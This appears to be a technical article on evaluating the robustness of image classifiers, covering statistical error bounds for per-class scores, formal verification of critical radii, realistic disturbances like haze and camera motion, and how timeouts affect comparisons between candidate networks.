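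This replacement isn't valid because Hoeffding's inequality requires every possible value to lie in the range, and a range estimated from a sample can't guarantee that. Levy and colleagues argue that five standard deviations on each side cover all but about one in a million values of a normal distribution. But the ship average is 99.52%, less than a fifth of a standard deviation below the maximum of 100%, and a normal curve with those figures would put over 40% of the images above 100%. They cite RoMA's Anderson-Darling test to justify normality, but that test examines noisy copies of a single image, not the scores of different images.

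The shortcut can fail when a sample misses every fragile image. Suppose 5.1% of a class's images always fail under noise and the rest never do, so the true score is 94.9%. A sample of 100 images has about a 0.5% chance of missing all the fragile ones. The average is then 100% and the standard deviation is zero, so the tool would report no chance of an error above 5 points, even though the actual error is 5.1 points.

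The 5-point tolerance itself is probably reasonable for the published scores. Hoeffding's inequality has a sharper form, which takes advantage of the fact that values between 0 and 1 can't vary much when their mean is close to 1. If the true mean is μ, the probability of an average of $p$ or higher, for $p>\mu$, is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-n\left[p\ln\frac{p}{\mu}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\mu}\right]\right).$$

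For a true ship score of 94.52%, five points below the reported one, this gives 1.9%. So even without assuming normality, 100 representative images are fairly good evidence that the reported score is not five points too high, although the evidence is weaker than the reported 0.16% suggests.

### Why 100 images cannot rank the classes

A tolerance of 5 points is much too coarse for comparing scores that differ by 0.39. To separate airplane from ship, each score would need a margin of about half the gap, or ±0.195 points. With plain Hoeffding at 95% confidence, the number of images needed per class is

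$$n=\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times0.00195^2}\approx 485{,}000.$$

Levy and colleagues nevertheless describe airplane as significantly more robust than the other classes. The results don't support this even by ordinary standard errors, which are far more lenient than Hoeffding's inequality. The published error probabilities imply a standard deviation of about 2.6 points for ship and at most 2.0 for airplane, so the gap is only 1.2 to 1.5 standard errors. RoMA's experiment on VGG16 provides good evidence that classes differ in robustness, but gRoMA's experiment on DenseNet does not.

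The error bound also assumes that each point score is exact, although RoMA's scores were on average 0.36 points too high in the six comparisons that Levy and colleagues completed against Exact Count. The errors on DenseNet may be smaller, but sampling more images does not remove an error that shifts every image's score in the same direction.

### Tighter error bounds

Much of the requirement for 485,000 images comes from the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality. As *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out, Hoeffding's interval in effect assumes the largest possible variance, 1/4. That corresponds to a standard deviation of 50 points, about 19 times the standard deviation for ship.

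The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the variance observed in the sample and still needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, give its margin for values between 0 and 1. With $s$ for the sample standard deviation, α for the accepted chance of error and $L$ for $\ln(4/\alpha)$, it is

$$s\,\sqrt{2L/n}\;+\;\frac{7L}{3(n-1)}.$$

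With the ship standard deviation of 2.6 points and α = 0.05, the margin is 11.1 points for 100 images and 1.3 points for 1,000, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 13.6 and 4.3. A margin of ±0.195 points would take about 9,000 images, instead of the 485,000 needed with Hoeffding. The second term, which doesn't depend on the standard deviation, allows for rare values that the sample missed and makes the margin wide for small samples.

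Newer methods place a series of hypothetical bets on the scores against a proposed value of the mean, and reject that value if the bettor would have won too much. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* proves that, for large samples, the resulting confidence intervals are at least as narrow as a Bernstein interval computed with the true variance. *STaR-Bets* (2025) presents a betting scheme designed for small samples.

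Intervals based on the standard error, such as the t interval, are narrower but have no such guarantee. André and colleagues compared interval methods by drawing thousands of synthetic samples from distributions fitted to real medical-imaging results. Hoeffding intervals were typically more than three times as wide as t intervals, and empirical Bernstein intervals were still more than twice as wide at 2,000 observations. However, the narrower intervals needed more observations to become reliable when the values were skewed, and outliers often explained the worst failures. Point scores are very skewed, with most images close to 100% and a few far below. A t interval is good enough for exploring which classes look weak, but a claim that a class meets a safety requirement should rest on a bound that allows for fragile images missing from the sample.

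### Fragile inputs behind a high average

RoMA's cat scores have a mean failure probability of 2.888% and a standard deviation of 8.77 points. Scores would have roughly that mean and spread if about 90% of cat images never failed and the other 10% failed 30% of the time. The truck figures would fit if only 2% of images failed 30% of the time and the rest never failed. Other distributions would fit too, and Levy and Katz don't publish the individual scores, but standard deviations this large show that the failures are concentrated in a minority of images.

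The choice of summary determines whether such a minority is visible. In the invented example below, each candidate has point scores for 1,000 images of one class. Candidate A scores 100% on 900 images and 97% on the other 100. Candidate B scores 100% on 995 and 40% on the other five.

| Summary | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Median | 100% | 100% |
| 5th percentile | 97% | 100% |
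| Mean of the worst tenth | 97% | 97% |
| Share of images below 99% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Minimum | 97% | 40% |

The mean is the right summary for estimating how often the system will fail, if the sample reflects how often different images occur in service. By that measure, A and B are equally good. But the mean is less suitable when the same input recurs. If a car passes one of B's five fragile signs every morning, B will have a 60% failure rate on that sign, however rare such signs are in general.

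Levy and colleagues suggest the median as an alternative to the mean, but it is a poor choice for safety because up to half the images could fail without affecting it. André and colleagues included the median and the trimmed mean, which discards extreme values, because outliers affect them less, but in a safety assessment the outliers are the images that matter most.

Real networks with the same median can differ in this way. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) scored 20 networks that analyse microscope images of tissue. It gave each image a margin that is positive if the network's representation depends more on biology than on confounding factors. CONCH and Virchow2 had the same median margin, 0.20, but 22.5% of CONCH's margins were zero or negative, compared with 12.9% of Virchow2's. The worst tenth of CONCH's margins averaged −0.20, compared with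 −0.11 for Virchow2. A third network, H-optimus-0, had a larger share of zero or negative margins than CONCH (31.5%) but a better average for its worst tenth (−0.15), so these two measures can rank networks differently.

The minimum is the score of the worst image in the sample, but it tends to fall as the sample grows and gives little indication of how common such images are. A low percentile is more stable, although the 5th percentile misses all five of candidate B's fragile images. A third option is the share of images whose failure probability exceeds a chosen tolerance. Mu and Lim measure this share, and *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) tries to minimise it in training. It is easy to bound. If none of 299 independently drawn images exceeds the tolerance, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the class do, because $0.99^{299}$ is just below 0.05. The bound depends on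 correct point scores near the tolerance, so counting failures directly is safer there than using RoMA's fitted curve.

*GF-Score* scores each class by averaging a guaranteed lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the prediction, and also reports the weakest class's score. One of its CIFAR-10 networks, Augustin2020, ranked second of 17 on the overall average but fifth on the weakest class, where it scored 0.218 and the second-ranked network scored 0.288. With 1,000 images per class, a plain Hoeffding bound gives a margin of ±0.069 on each class score, so this difference is uncertain. The problem is worse with many classes. Two networks for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, scored zero on their weakest class despite positive overall averages. With the standard test set's 50 images per class, the margin would be about ±0.41 on a scale that ends at 1.25. The lowest of a thousand uncertain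 averages will usually be too low, because it tends to come from a class whose sampled images happened to score low.

### Counting the inputs a network already gets wrong

gRoMA skips images that the network already misclassifies. DenseNet mislabels 6.3% of test images overall, far more than the 0.09% to 0.48% failure rates that gRoMA reports under noise. The per-class score of 99.52% for ships therefore covers only images that DenseNet labels correctly without noise, and is not its accuracy on ships.

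Levy and Katz didn't exclude misclassified images from RoMA's table, so an image of a cat that the network always labels "dog" can score 100%. They also describe the classes in some places by the input's label and in others by the network's prediction, which would put a cat mistaken for a dog in two different classes.

The remedy is the same as for whole networks, where multiplying the score by accuracy reversed the ranking of two CIFAR-10 networks. For one class, the multiplier is recall, the share of the class's images that the network labels correctly without noise. If recall is $r$ and the average point score over the correctly labelled images is $s$, then $r\times s$ is the probability that the network labels a random image of the class correctly and passes under random noise. Suppose candidate A has a recall of 96% for stop signs and a per-class score of 99.5%, while candidate B has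 92% and 99.9%. The products are 95.5% and 91.9%. B has the better robustness score, but it fails on about 8 stop signs in 100, while A fails on fewer than 5.

This product counts an initially misclassified image as a complete failure, even though noise sometimes corrects a mistake. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) avoids this by averaging the loss over both inputs and perturbations. If $q$ is the probability that noise turns a wrong answer into the right one, and the point scores count every change of label as a failure, the result for a class is

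$$r\,s+(1-r)\,q.$$

An engineer can estimate a class's accuracy under noise directly by adding noise to every test image of the class, including the misclassified ones, and counting the correct answers. This method needs no separate rule for which images to exclude.

Recall usually contributes most of the uncertainty in the combined result. A recall of 96% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 0.62 points, while an average point score with a standard deviation of 6 points over the 960 correct images has a standard error of 0.19 points. Testing more images would therefore reduce the error of the combined result, but adding more noisy copies of each image would hardly change it.

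RoMA and recall treat low-confidence errors differently. With a confidence threshold of 0.6, RoMA passes a noisy copy that the network mislabels with a confidence of 0.55, but the same answer on a clean image counts as a mistake in recall. Engineers who rely on low-confidence warnings should apply the threshold to both clean and noisy images, and report how often each candidate would issue a warning.

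## Measuring the largest disturbance each input provably survives

The critical radius, ε*, is the largest perturbation size at which no perturbation, however unlikely, can make the network misclassify the input. A large critical radius therefore rules out an easy attack, which a high point score does not. Random sampling can't establish the critical radius, because a sample never covers every possible perturbation. Establishing it requires a verifier, a program that analyzes all of them mathematically at once.

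### How a verifier decides one query

A verification query combines a network, a correctly classified input $x_0$ with true label $y$, and a perturbation size ε. The verifier looks for a counterexample, meaning an input $x$ for which

$$\lVert x-x_0\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad N(x)[j]\ge N(x)[y]\ \text{ for some } j\neq y.$$

If it can show that none exists, the network is robust at $x_0$ for that ε.

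Most verifiers work best on networks made of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged (on) and turn a negative one into zero (off). Fixing whether each unit is on or off makes the whole network linear, and a linear query is easy to solve. But a network with 8,000 units has $2^{8000}$ on-off combinations, and the leading verifiers avoid checking them all by using branch and bound. They first compute rough limits on the output scores over all allowed inputs. If the limits rule out a wrong answer, the verifier stops. If not, it splits the query into two smaller cases, for example with a certain unit on in one and off in the other, and computes tighter limits for each.

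A toy network with a single input number shows why splitting helps. Suppose the correct label's score exceeds the runner-up's by

$$0.3-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-x),$$

and the query is about $x_0=0.5$ with ε = 0.2. Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 0.2, so the rough limits show only that the gap is at least 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, which leaves a wrong answer possible. But the two units are never on together. Above 0.5 the second term is zero, and below 0.5 the first term is zero. The gap is therefore at least 0.1 in both cases, and the network is robust.

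A complete verifier keeps splitting until it has a proof or a counterexample, while an incomplete one may stop earlier and return "unknown". In the toy network, the rough limits alone prove robustness only for ε below 0.15, although the true critical radius is 0.3. Even a complete verifier can run out of time or memory, because verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks and no known method is fast in every case. In practice, each query ends in a proof of robustness, a counterexample or a timeout.

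### Finding the critical radius by repeated queries

For a correctly classified input, the critical radius is

$$\varepsilon^*(x_0)=\sup\{\varepsilon:\ \arg\max N(x)=y\ \text{ for every } x \text{ with } \lVert x-x_0\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\}.$$

A misclassified input has a critical radius of zero.

Each query tests only one value of ε, but the answers are monotonic. A proof at ε = 0.02 covers all smaller perturbations, and a counterexample at 0.02 remains valid at every larger ε. A binary search can therefore halve the remaining range with each query. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, searched 200 values from 0.001 to 0.399, which takes at most eight queries if all of them finish. If the verifier proves robustness at 0.003 and finds a counterexample at 0.005, they record 0.003, so the recorded radius never exceeds the true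 one.

Timeouts make the result less precise. Suppose the verifier proves robustness at 0.021, times out at 0.023 and 0.025, and finds a counterexample at 0.027. The recorded radius is then 0.021. Bosman and colleagues call the distance from this radius to the counterexample, here 0.006, the verification gap. To lose less time on slow queries, they ran two queries at once and stopped either one as soon as the other's answer made it unnecessary.

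On small networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, this search took about 12 queries and 3.5 hours of processor time per image. At that rate, 1,000 images would take nearly five months on one processor core. RoMA scored 10,000 images in under an hour, but it doesn't prove its results.

### Robustness distributions and a reversed ranking

The critical radii of all the inputs in a test set form a robustness distribution. It gives the robust accuracy at every ε, because robust accuracy is simply the share of inputs whose critical radius is at least ε. Restricting the count to one true class $c$ gives robust recall:

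$$\text{robust recall}_c(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{number of inputs of class } c \text{ with } \varepsilon^*\ge\varepsilon}{\text{number of inputs of class } c}\qquad(\varepsilon>0).$$

The robustness ranking of two candidates can reverse as ε grows. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues (2024) measured critical radii for three MNIST networks, using 100 training images and 100 test images of each digit. Two of the networks compare as follows.

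| Perturbation size | mnist-net, published | relu_4_1024, published | mnist-net, all images | relu_4_1024, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 94.8% | 93.9% | 92.4% | 87.8% |
| 0.04 | 40.4% | 71.9% | 39.4% | 67.2% |

The published figures must leave out images that the network already misclassifies, since relu_4_1024 labels only 935 of the 1,000 test images correctly and couldn't otherwise reach 93.9%. The last two columns count those images as failures, assuming the published figures describe the test images. The ranking reverses either way, but at ε = 0.012 the correction turns a near tie into a clear lead for mnist-net.

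In 2025, Bosman and colleagues found the same reversal on a different sample of 100 training images. mnist-net led relu_4_1024 by 100% to 93% at 0.012 but trailed it by 49% to 66% at 0.04. Compared with mnist-net, relu_4_1024 has more very fragile images but a higher median radius, which a single figure for robust accuracy doesn't show. Bosman and colleagues add that a domain expert must choose an acceptable ε before such a figure can be computed, when the knowledge needed to choose it may not exist yet. With a distribution, that decision can wait, but someone still has to judge whether disturbances of 0.012 or of 0.04 matter, because the choice between these two networks depends on it.

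The two networks also tend to be fragile on different images. The rank correlation between their critical radii was only 0.13 on test images, and it averaged 0.39 across all pairs of the 12 networks in the 2025 study. Testing one candidate therefore gives limited information about which images will be difficult for another.

### What the shape of a distribution can predict

For 11 of those 12 networks, the critical radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a normal curve. Bosman and colleagues suggest that engineers could use this pattern to predict the robustness of unseen images without testing large numbers of them.

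A fitted log-normal curve is useful for describing the middle of the distribution but risky for the fragile end. If the median radius were 0.04 and the logarithms had a standard deviation of 0.5, the curve would put 0.8% of images below 0.012. A sample of 100 images would contain about one of them, so it could hardly reveal an error in that figure. RoMA's normal curve has the same weakness. The log-normal fit also failed for networks trained against computed attacks, which are natural candidates for a safety-critical role. Bosman and colleagues retrained two of the MNIST networks against such attacks, each by two methods, and the radii for the test images failed the log-normal test on all four resulting networks.

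The 2025 study also found no significant difference between training and test images for any of the 12 networks, and concluded that training images are enough to assess a network's overall robustness. But the 2024 study, which used about ten times as many images, detected a difference for mnist-net. The per-class comparisons also showed a difference for about a quarter of the 30 combinations of network and digit. Test images are therefore the safer choice, especially when a requirement concerns a single class.

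### Differences between classes and between networks

Both studies compare distributions with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For each value of ε, the test compares the share of images with radii below ε in two samples, and it uses the largest difference. With 100 images in each sample, a difference of about 19 percentage points is significant at the usual 5% level.

By the p-values that Bosman and colleagues published for the test images, about four in five pairs of digits differed significantly in robustness within the same network. All three pairs of networks differed significantly on every digit. One network can be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a second, so the overall distribution isn't enough to compare them when one class matters more than the rest.

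A significant difference between two distributions doesn't show which network is better, because the distributions can cross, as the overall ones did. An engineer should compare robust recall at the relevant disturbance sizes and include the misclassified images. On the full test set, relu_4_1024 mislabels 17% of the eights, so its robust recall on that digit can't exceed 83% at any ε, however large the radii of the correctly classified eights are.

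### Proving that a specific mistake cannot happen

The queries described so far are one-to-any: the verifier accepts any wrong label as a counterexample. In one-to-one verification, it looks only for perturbations that make the network choose a named wrong label $t$. This gives a separate radius for each possible mistake:

$$\varepsilon^*_t(x_0)=\sup\{\varepsilon:\ \arg\max N(x)\neq t\ \text{ for every } x \text{ with } \lVert x-x_0\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\}.$$

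The ordinary critical radius is the smallest of these, because the network first fails when the nearest wrong label takes over.

Bosman and colleagues illustrate this with speed limits. Mistaking a 130 km/h sign for a stop sign is far worse than mistaking it for a 120 km/h sign. In a hypothetical case, candidate A first misreads a certain stop sign as a danger sign at ε = 0.02 and as a speed limit at 0.06, while candidate B first makes both mistakes at 0.03. B has the larger critical radius, but if only the speed-limit mistake could cause a crash, A would be the better choice for that sign.

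One-to-one verification resembles a confusion matrix, the table that counts how often a network gives each label to each true class. A zero in that table means only that no undisturbed test image produced that mistake, while the one-to-one radii show how large a disturbance would be needed to produce it. A full table for ten classes requires nine searches per image, and Bosman and colleagues ran them only for the digit 9. About 85% of the pairs of wrong labels had significantly different distributions of radii on the test images. Other digits may show smaller differences, because they chose 9 after earlier work found that its errors varied the most between wrong labels.

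*Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (Downing and Bultan, 2025) fills in a similar table by sampling. Its tool draws random samples at a fixed distance from each of many correctly classified inputs and sorts the misclassifications by true and predicted label. It measures distance with the Euclidean norm instead of the largest change to any pixel. The fault count is the number of misclassified samples, and the fault coverage is the number of different pairs of true and predicted labels among them. With ten classes, 90 such pairs are possible. In two hours with 1,000 digit images, the tool found 10,798 faults covering 56 pairs in the network LeNet1, but only 554 faults covering 16 pairs in LeNet5.

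A faster network gets through more samples in two hours, so these counts aren't failure rates, but speed is unlikely to explain a difference of almost twentyfold. An empty cell doesn't prove that the network never makes that mistake. The method's main advantage is scale, since it needs only the network's outputs and ran on networks with 1,000 classes. In a network that reads Chinese street signs with 98% accuracy, it found 390 samples in which the network mistook a warning sign with an exclamation mark for a crosswalk sign. An engineer could use such a result to decide which mistakes are worth checking with one-to-one verification.

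A large enough perturbation can turn a picture of one class into a genuine picture of another, in which case the network's classification should change. Single-input verification ignores this problem, but Downing and Bultan's tool discards misclassified samples that lie within the chosen distance of two inputs with different labels. At larger distances, this removed 2 to 4% of the reported faults. In other cases, a domain expert has to judge whether a counterexample is a real mistake.

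### Haze, contrast and blur

Pixel noise of limited size is a poor model of weather. White haze of 60% turns a dark pixel with a brightness of 0.2 into one of 0.68, a change twelve times larger than ε = 0.04. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, replace the perturbation size with the level of a realistic disturbance. Their haze model mixes each pixel $x_i$ with a fog colour $C$:

$$x_i'=(1-h)\,x_i+h\,C,$$

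where the haze level $h$ runs from 0 for the original image to 1 for a solid block of colour. Although the pixels change a lot, they all depend on the single number $h$. The verifier therefore has to search a line of images instead of a region with thousands of dimensions.

Paterson and colleagues used formal verification only for haze on small ReLU networks. For contrast and blur, DeepCert tests images at individual levels of disturbance. The contrast formula stretches brightness away from the midpoint, 0.5, and the blur formula replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.

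Paterson and colleagues tested six networks on seven classes of German speed-limit sign and found that the ranking depended on both the kind of disturbance and its level. Network 3A was the most accurate on clear images, with 98.8% against 98.4% for 3B. It also led at most haze levels, but 3B overtook it above a level of about 0.7 and did better than 3A under contrast changes. Network 2B withstood haze relatively well but handled contrast changes poorly. Paterson and colleagues suggest that a system able to measure the haze level could switch between networks as conditions change.

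Candidates can rank differently under pixel noise than under haze on the same image, as the two simplest networks show. The figures below are the levels at which a verifier found the first misclassification.

| Test image | Pixel noise, 1A | Pixel noise, 1B | Haze, 1A | Haze, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |

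On image 4, network 1B withstands three times as much pixel noise as 1A but less haze. On each of the other two images, the networks have equal noise limits but clearly different haze limits, and the network that withstands more haze differs between the two images.

A high score under haze can also be meaningless. Recognition of the 50 km/h sign hardly declined in 3A and 3B as haze increased, because both networks label a solid block of fog colour "50 km/h". In service, such a network would report a 50 km/h limit in fog too thick for any sign to be visible. Engineers should therefore check how a candidate classifies an image that contains no information before they treat a high score for any class as evidence of robustness.

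DeepCert also shows why a binary search needs proofs instead of individual tests. One small network correctly labelled a photograph of a truck at a haze level of 0.05, called it an automobile from about 0.07 to 0.15, recognised the truck again at 0.18, and failed again at 0.365. The search based on individual tests skipped the first failure and returned 0.365, while the verifier returned 0.0723. Binary search is reliable only for a monotonic property, such as being correct at every level up to $h$, and being correct at level $h$ alone is not monotonic. The two methods agreed on all 30 images that Paterson and colleagues checked in the speed-sign study, so such cases may be uncommon, but when they occur, individual tests make a network look safer than it is.

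### The Airbus runway-object classifier

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, applied verification to a prototype neural network from Airbus. The network classifies small greyscale images taken from a taxiing aircraft as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or no object. It has about 8,000 ReLU units and labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly.

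The study covers pixel noise, brightness changes that add the same amount to every pixel, and contrast changes that multiply each pixel's difference from a fixed mean by the same factor. A verifier can handle this form of contrast because it is linear in the factor. Elboher and colleagues represent brightness and contrast as an extra first layer of the network, so they can use an ordinary verifier unmodified.

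The evaluation also covered combinations of five noise levels and six brightness levels. Testing all 30 combinations for each image would be slow, but the results are monotonic in both noise and brightness change, so many can be inferred. The search starts with the most noise and the least brightness change. If the verifier finds a counterexample, every larger brightness change at that noise level must also fail, so the search moves to a lower noise level. If the verifier finds a proof, every lower noise level at that brightness must also pass, so the search moves to a larger brightness change. Following the border between passes and failures in this way supplied 59% of the answers without a call to the verifier, and a binary search over contrast levels avoided 62% of the calls. Even with a limit of 80 hours per image, the analysis of noise and brightness finished for only 1,097 of the 1,145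 images.

The classifier was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. Elboher and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because lighting is hard to predict, whereas engineers can reduce some of the camera's noise. But part of the result follows from the definitions. Raising every pixel by 0.1 is one of the perturbations that noise of size 0.1 allows, as is a 10% contrast change. A network that withstands noise of a given size therefore also withstands brightness and contrast changes of that size, so the reverse ranking is impossible. Only the size of the gap is informative about this network, and it shows that the most harmful perturbations are usually not uniform changes in lighting.

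### Moving the camera

A change of viewpoint moves the contents of an image, so even a slight turn of the camera can change pixels near an edge from black to white. For a flat object such as a road sign, a formula called a homography describes this movement exactly by mapping each point in one view to the corresponding point in another. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use it to calculate a curve for each pixel, showing how its value changes as the camera turns or shifts. They place straight-line segments above and below each curve, calculate a limit on how far the curve could cross them, and move them outwards by that amount so that they are certain to enclose it. They then pass the segments to a verifier.

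On 100 MNIST images, the verifier proved robustness for 76% under sideways camera turns of up to 1°, for 25% up to 5°, and for none up to 10°. Durand and colleagues also examined a classifier that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could certify only 16% of its test images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. An aircraft on approach moves far more than that, so the method currently provides almost no guarantee for this network in flight.

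A low certified share doesn't prove that a network fails on the remaining images, because the straight-line limits also allow some images that no camera position would produce. Timeouts add more uncertainty. A German traffic-sign network had a certified share of 0% for all six kinds of camera movement, but 178 of its 600 queries timed out. The method also assumes a flat scene that nothing blocks from view.

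### The present scale and cost of verification

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest between verifiers. The main track had 3,373 queries on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%) on a machine with one graphics processor, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The organisers limited the total time for each set of related queries, usually to about six hours, so many queries had a limit of two minutes or less.

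The 94% success rate doesn't predict how verification will go for a particular candidate. The participants voted on which problems belonged in the main track, and the proposers of some image tasks removed easy queries to make the contest harder. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but some of its queries allowed only one pixel to change.

Finding a critical radius is harder than answering one query, because the search repeatedly tests disturbance sizes near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where queries take longest. Bosman and colleagues allowed up to an hour per query. Even so, for two convolutional networks that classify German traffic signs, timeouts or memory errors widened the verification gap for at least 85% of the test images. For several CIFAR-10 networks, queries for around half of the images returned no answer at any size. The researchers concluded that the distributions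 of critical radii for these two image collections were too imprecise to support general statements.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The contest deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and gives 10 for a correct one. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the verifier in fourth place, and one from the winner. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim of robustness depends on the verifier's computation being correct. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, it makes sense to run a second verifier on any result that decides between candidates.

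### Counting timeouts when comparing candidates

The share of images proved robust is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and adding the share that timed out gives an upper bound. One contributor to the contest trained pairs of networks with a standard and a wider architecture and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

| Images and perturbation size | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out | Possible robust accuracy |
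|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

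In the first pair, the standard network leads by almost six points if timeouts count as failures. If they all count as successes, the wide network leads by two points. The possible ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, so none of these comparisons shows which network has higher robust accuracy on the test images.

Leaving out the timeouts is the worst option. The first pair would then score 70.7% and 70.4%, which looks like a precise tie but is reliable only if the undecided images resemble the decided ones. That is unlikely, because queries near the boundary are the hardest to settle.

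Counting timeouts as failures is right for a safety claim, which should rest only on what the verifier has proved. It is less fair for ranking candidates, because it can penalise a more robust network for being harder to analyse. When Bosman and colleagues retrained a small MNIST network against computed attacks, its critical radii grew, but its queries timed out about 60 to 70 times as often.

For a fair comparison, engineers should give every candidate the same images, verifier, hardware and time limit, and report the proved and timed-out shares separately. One candidate is certainly ahead on those images only if its proved share exceeds the other's proved and timed-out shares combined. If neither is certainly ahead, engineers can rerun just the timed-out queries with more time or a different verifier, or use an attack program to search them for counterexamples. For the first pair in the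 table, that means 2,091 queries instead of 20,000.

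## Scoring a region of the input space

A point score or a critical radius describes the neighbourhood of one test input, but a classifier in service will receive inputs outside all the tested neighbourhoods. Two photographs of the same stop sign, taken from a moving car one second apart, can differ by far more than 0.04 in many pixels. Proofs of local robustness at both photographs don't cover a third taken between them.

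*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a classifier that takes a single number as input. It was trained on five examples, three of class 0 (at 0, 0.3 and 0.4) and two of class 1 (at 0.7 and 1), and it switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946. It labels all five examples correctly and is locally robust at each of them for ε = 0.005, yet at 0.693, increasing the input by 0.002 flips the answer. The five results would be the same if the switch were at 0.55, so they can't be used to locate the fragile inputs.

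### Two definitions of robustness over a region

The most natural requirement is that any two inputs in a region $D$ that are at most ε apart get the same label. This fails for every positive ε, however small, whenever $D$ is connected (all in one piece) and contains two predicted classes. If the network labels one input in $D$ "stop" and another "yield", a sequence of inputs in $D$ links them in steps no larger than ε. The label must change in at least one step, and the two inputs in that step violate the requirement.

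Izza and Marques-Silva prove this for the whole space of real-valued inputs and conclude that certifying robustness is futile. That conclusion is too strong, because they show only that no useful classifier can be locally robust everywhere. A proof of local robustness at one image still holds for that image. Every classifier has a boundary somewhere, and safety depends on whether real inputs lie close to it.

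Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by comparing confidence scores instead of labels. This gives the strict property that gRoMA's per-class score turns into a probability, here for a region $D$:

$$\forall x_1,x_2\in D:\ \lVert x_1-x_2\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ \forall l:\ |N(x_1)[l]-N(x_2)[l]|<\delta.$$

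Here δ is the allowed change in a label's confidence. (Katz and colleagues use the two letters the other way round.) The label may change near a boundary, as long as every confidence score changes by less than δ. The label stays the same if the top score exceeds the runner-up by at least 2δ, because a perturbation within the region lowers the top score by less than δ and raises any other by less than δ. With δ = 0.07, the label therefore stays the same for every input whose top two scores differ by at least 0.14.

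Proving the property takes a lot of computation because both inputs can vary, so a verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once. A large region also leaves more ReLU units that could be either on or off. Katz and colleagues introduced the definition in *Reluplex* (2017), a paper named after their verifier. The verifier could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred units, but could prove the property over a region only for networks with a few dozen.

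They therefore suggested applying the same limit on confidence changes around individual inputs. An ACAS Xu network met the limit around three of five arbitrary inputs at δ = 0.01, four at 0.02 and all five at 0.03. Engineers can compare two candidates' results only if they use the same region, ε, δ and confidence scale for both.

### A proved bound for confident predictions

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, return to labels but exclude inputs near the decision boundary. They define a prediction's margin as the predicted class's score minus the runner-up's. For each class, they look for the smallest threshold such that every input assigned to the class with at least that margin keeps its label under every allowed perturbation. A lower threshold is better because the guarantee covers more predictions.

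Their program, VHAGaR, searches for the largest-margin input whose label a perturbation can change. Any such input shows that the bound is at least as high as its margin, and a proof that none exists above a certain margin shows that the bound is at most that margin. The program can stop at any time and report both limits. A variant looks only for changes to one chosen wrong label. With a black 5 × 5 square at the centre of the image as the perturbation, one digit network had a bound of 2 for mistaking a five for a four and 13 for mistaking it for a zero.

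The table shows results for three MNIST networks at ε = 0.05, averaged over pairs of true and wrong labels. Each figure is a percentage of the highest margin that the network can give to any input.

| Network | Units | Limits on the bound | Highest fragile margin found among 70,000 dataset images | Highest margin of any dataset image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 50, trained against attacks | 100 | 57–58% | 26% | 73% |
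| conv1 | 550 | 23–44% | 12% | 30% |
| conv2 | 2,077 | 25% | 12% | 42% |

Checking 70,000 images missed inputs that the classifier labeled with much higher confidence but that a perturbation could still flip. But VHAGaR searches every possible input, including meaningless noise, so some of the inputs it found may never occur in service. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that excluding meaningless inputs would require a formal description of meaningful ones, which rarely exists.

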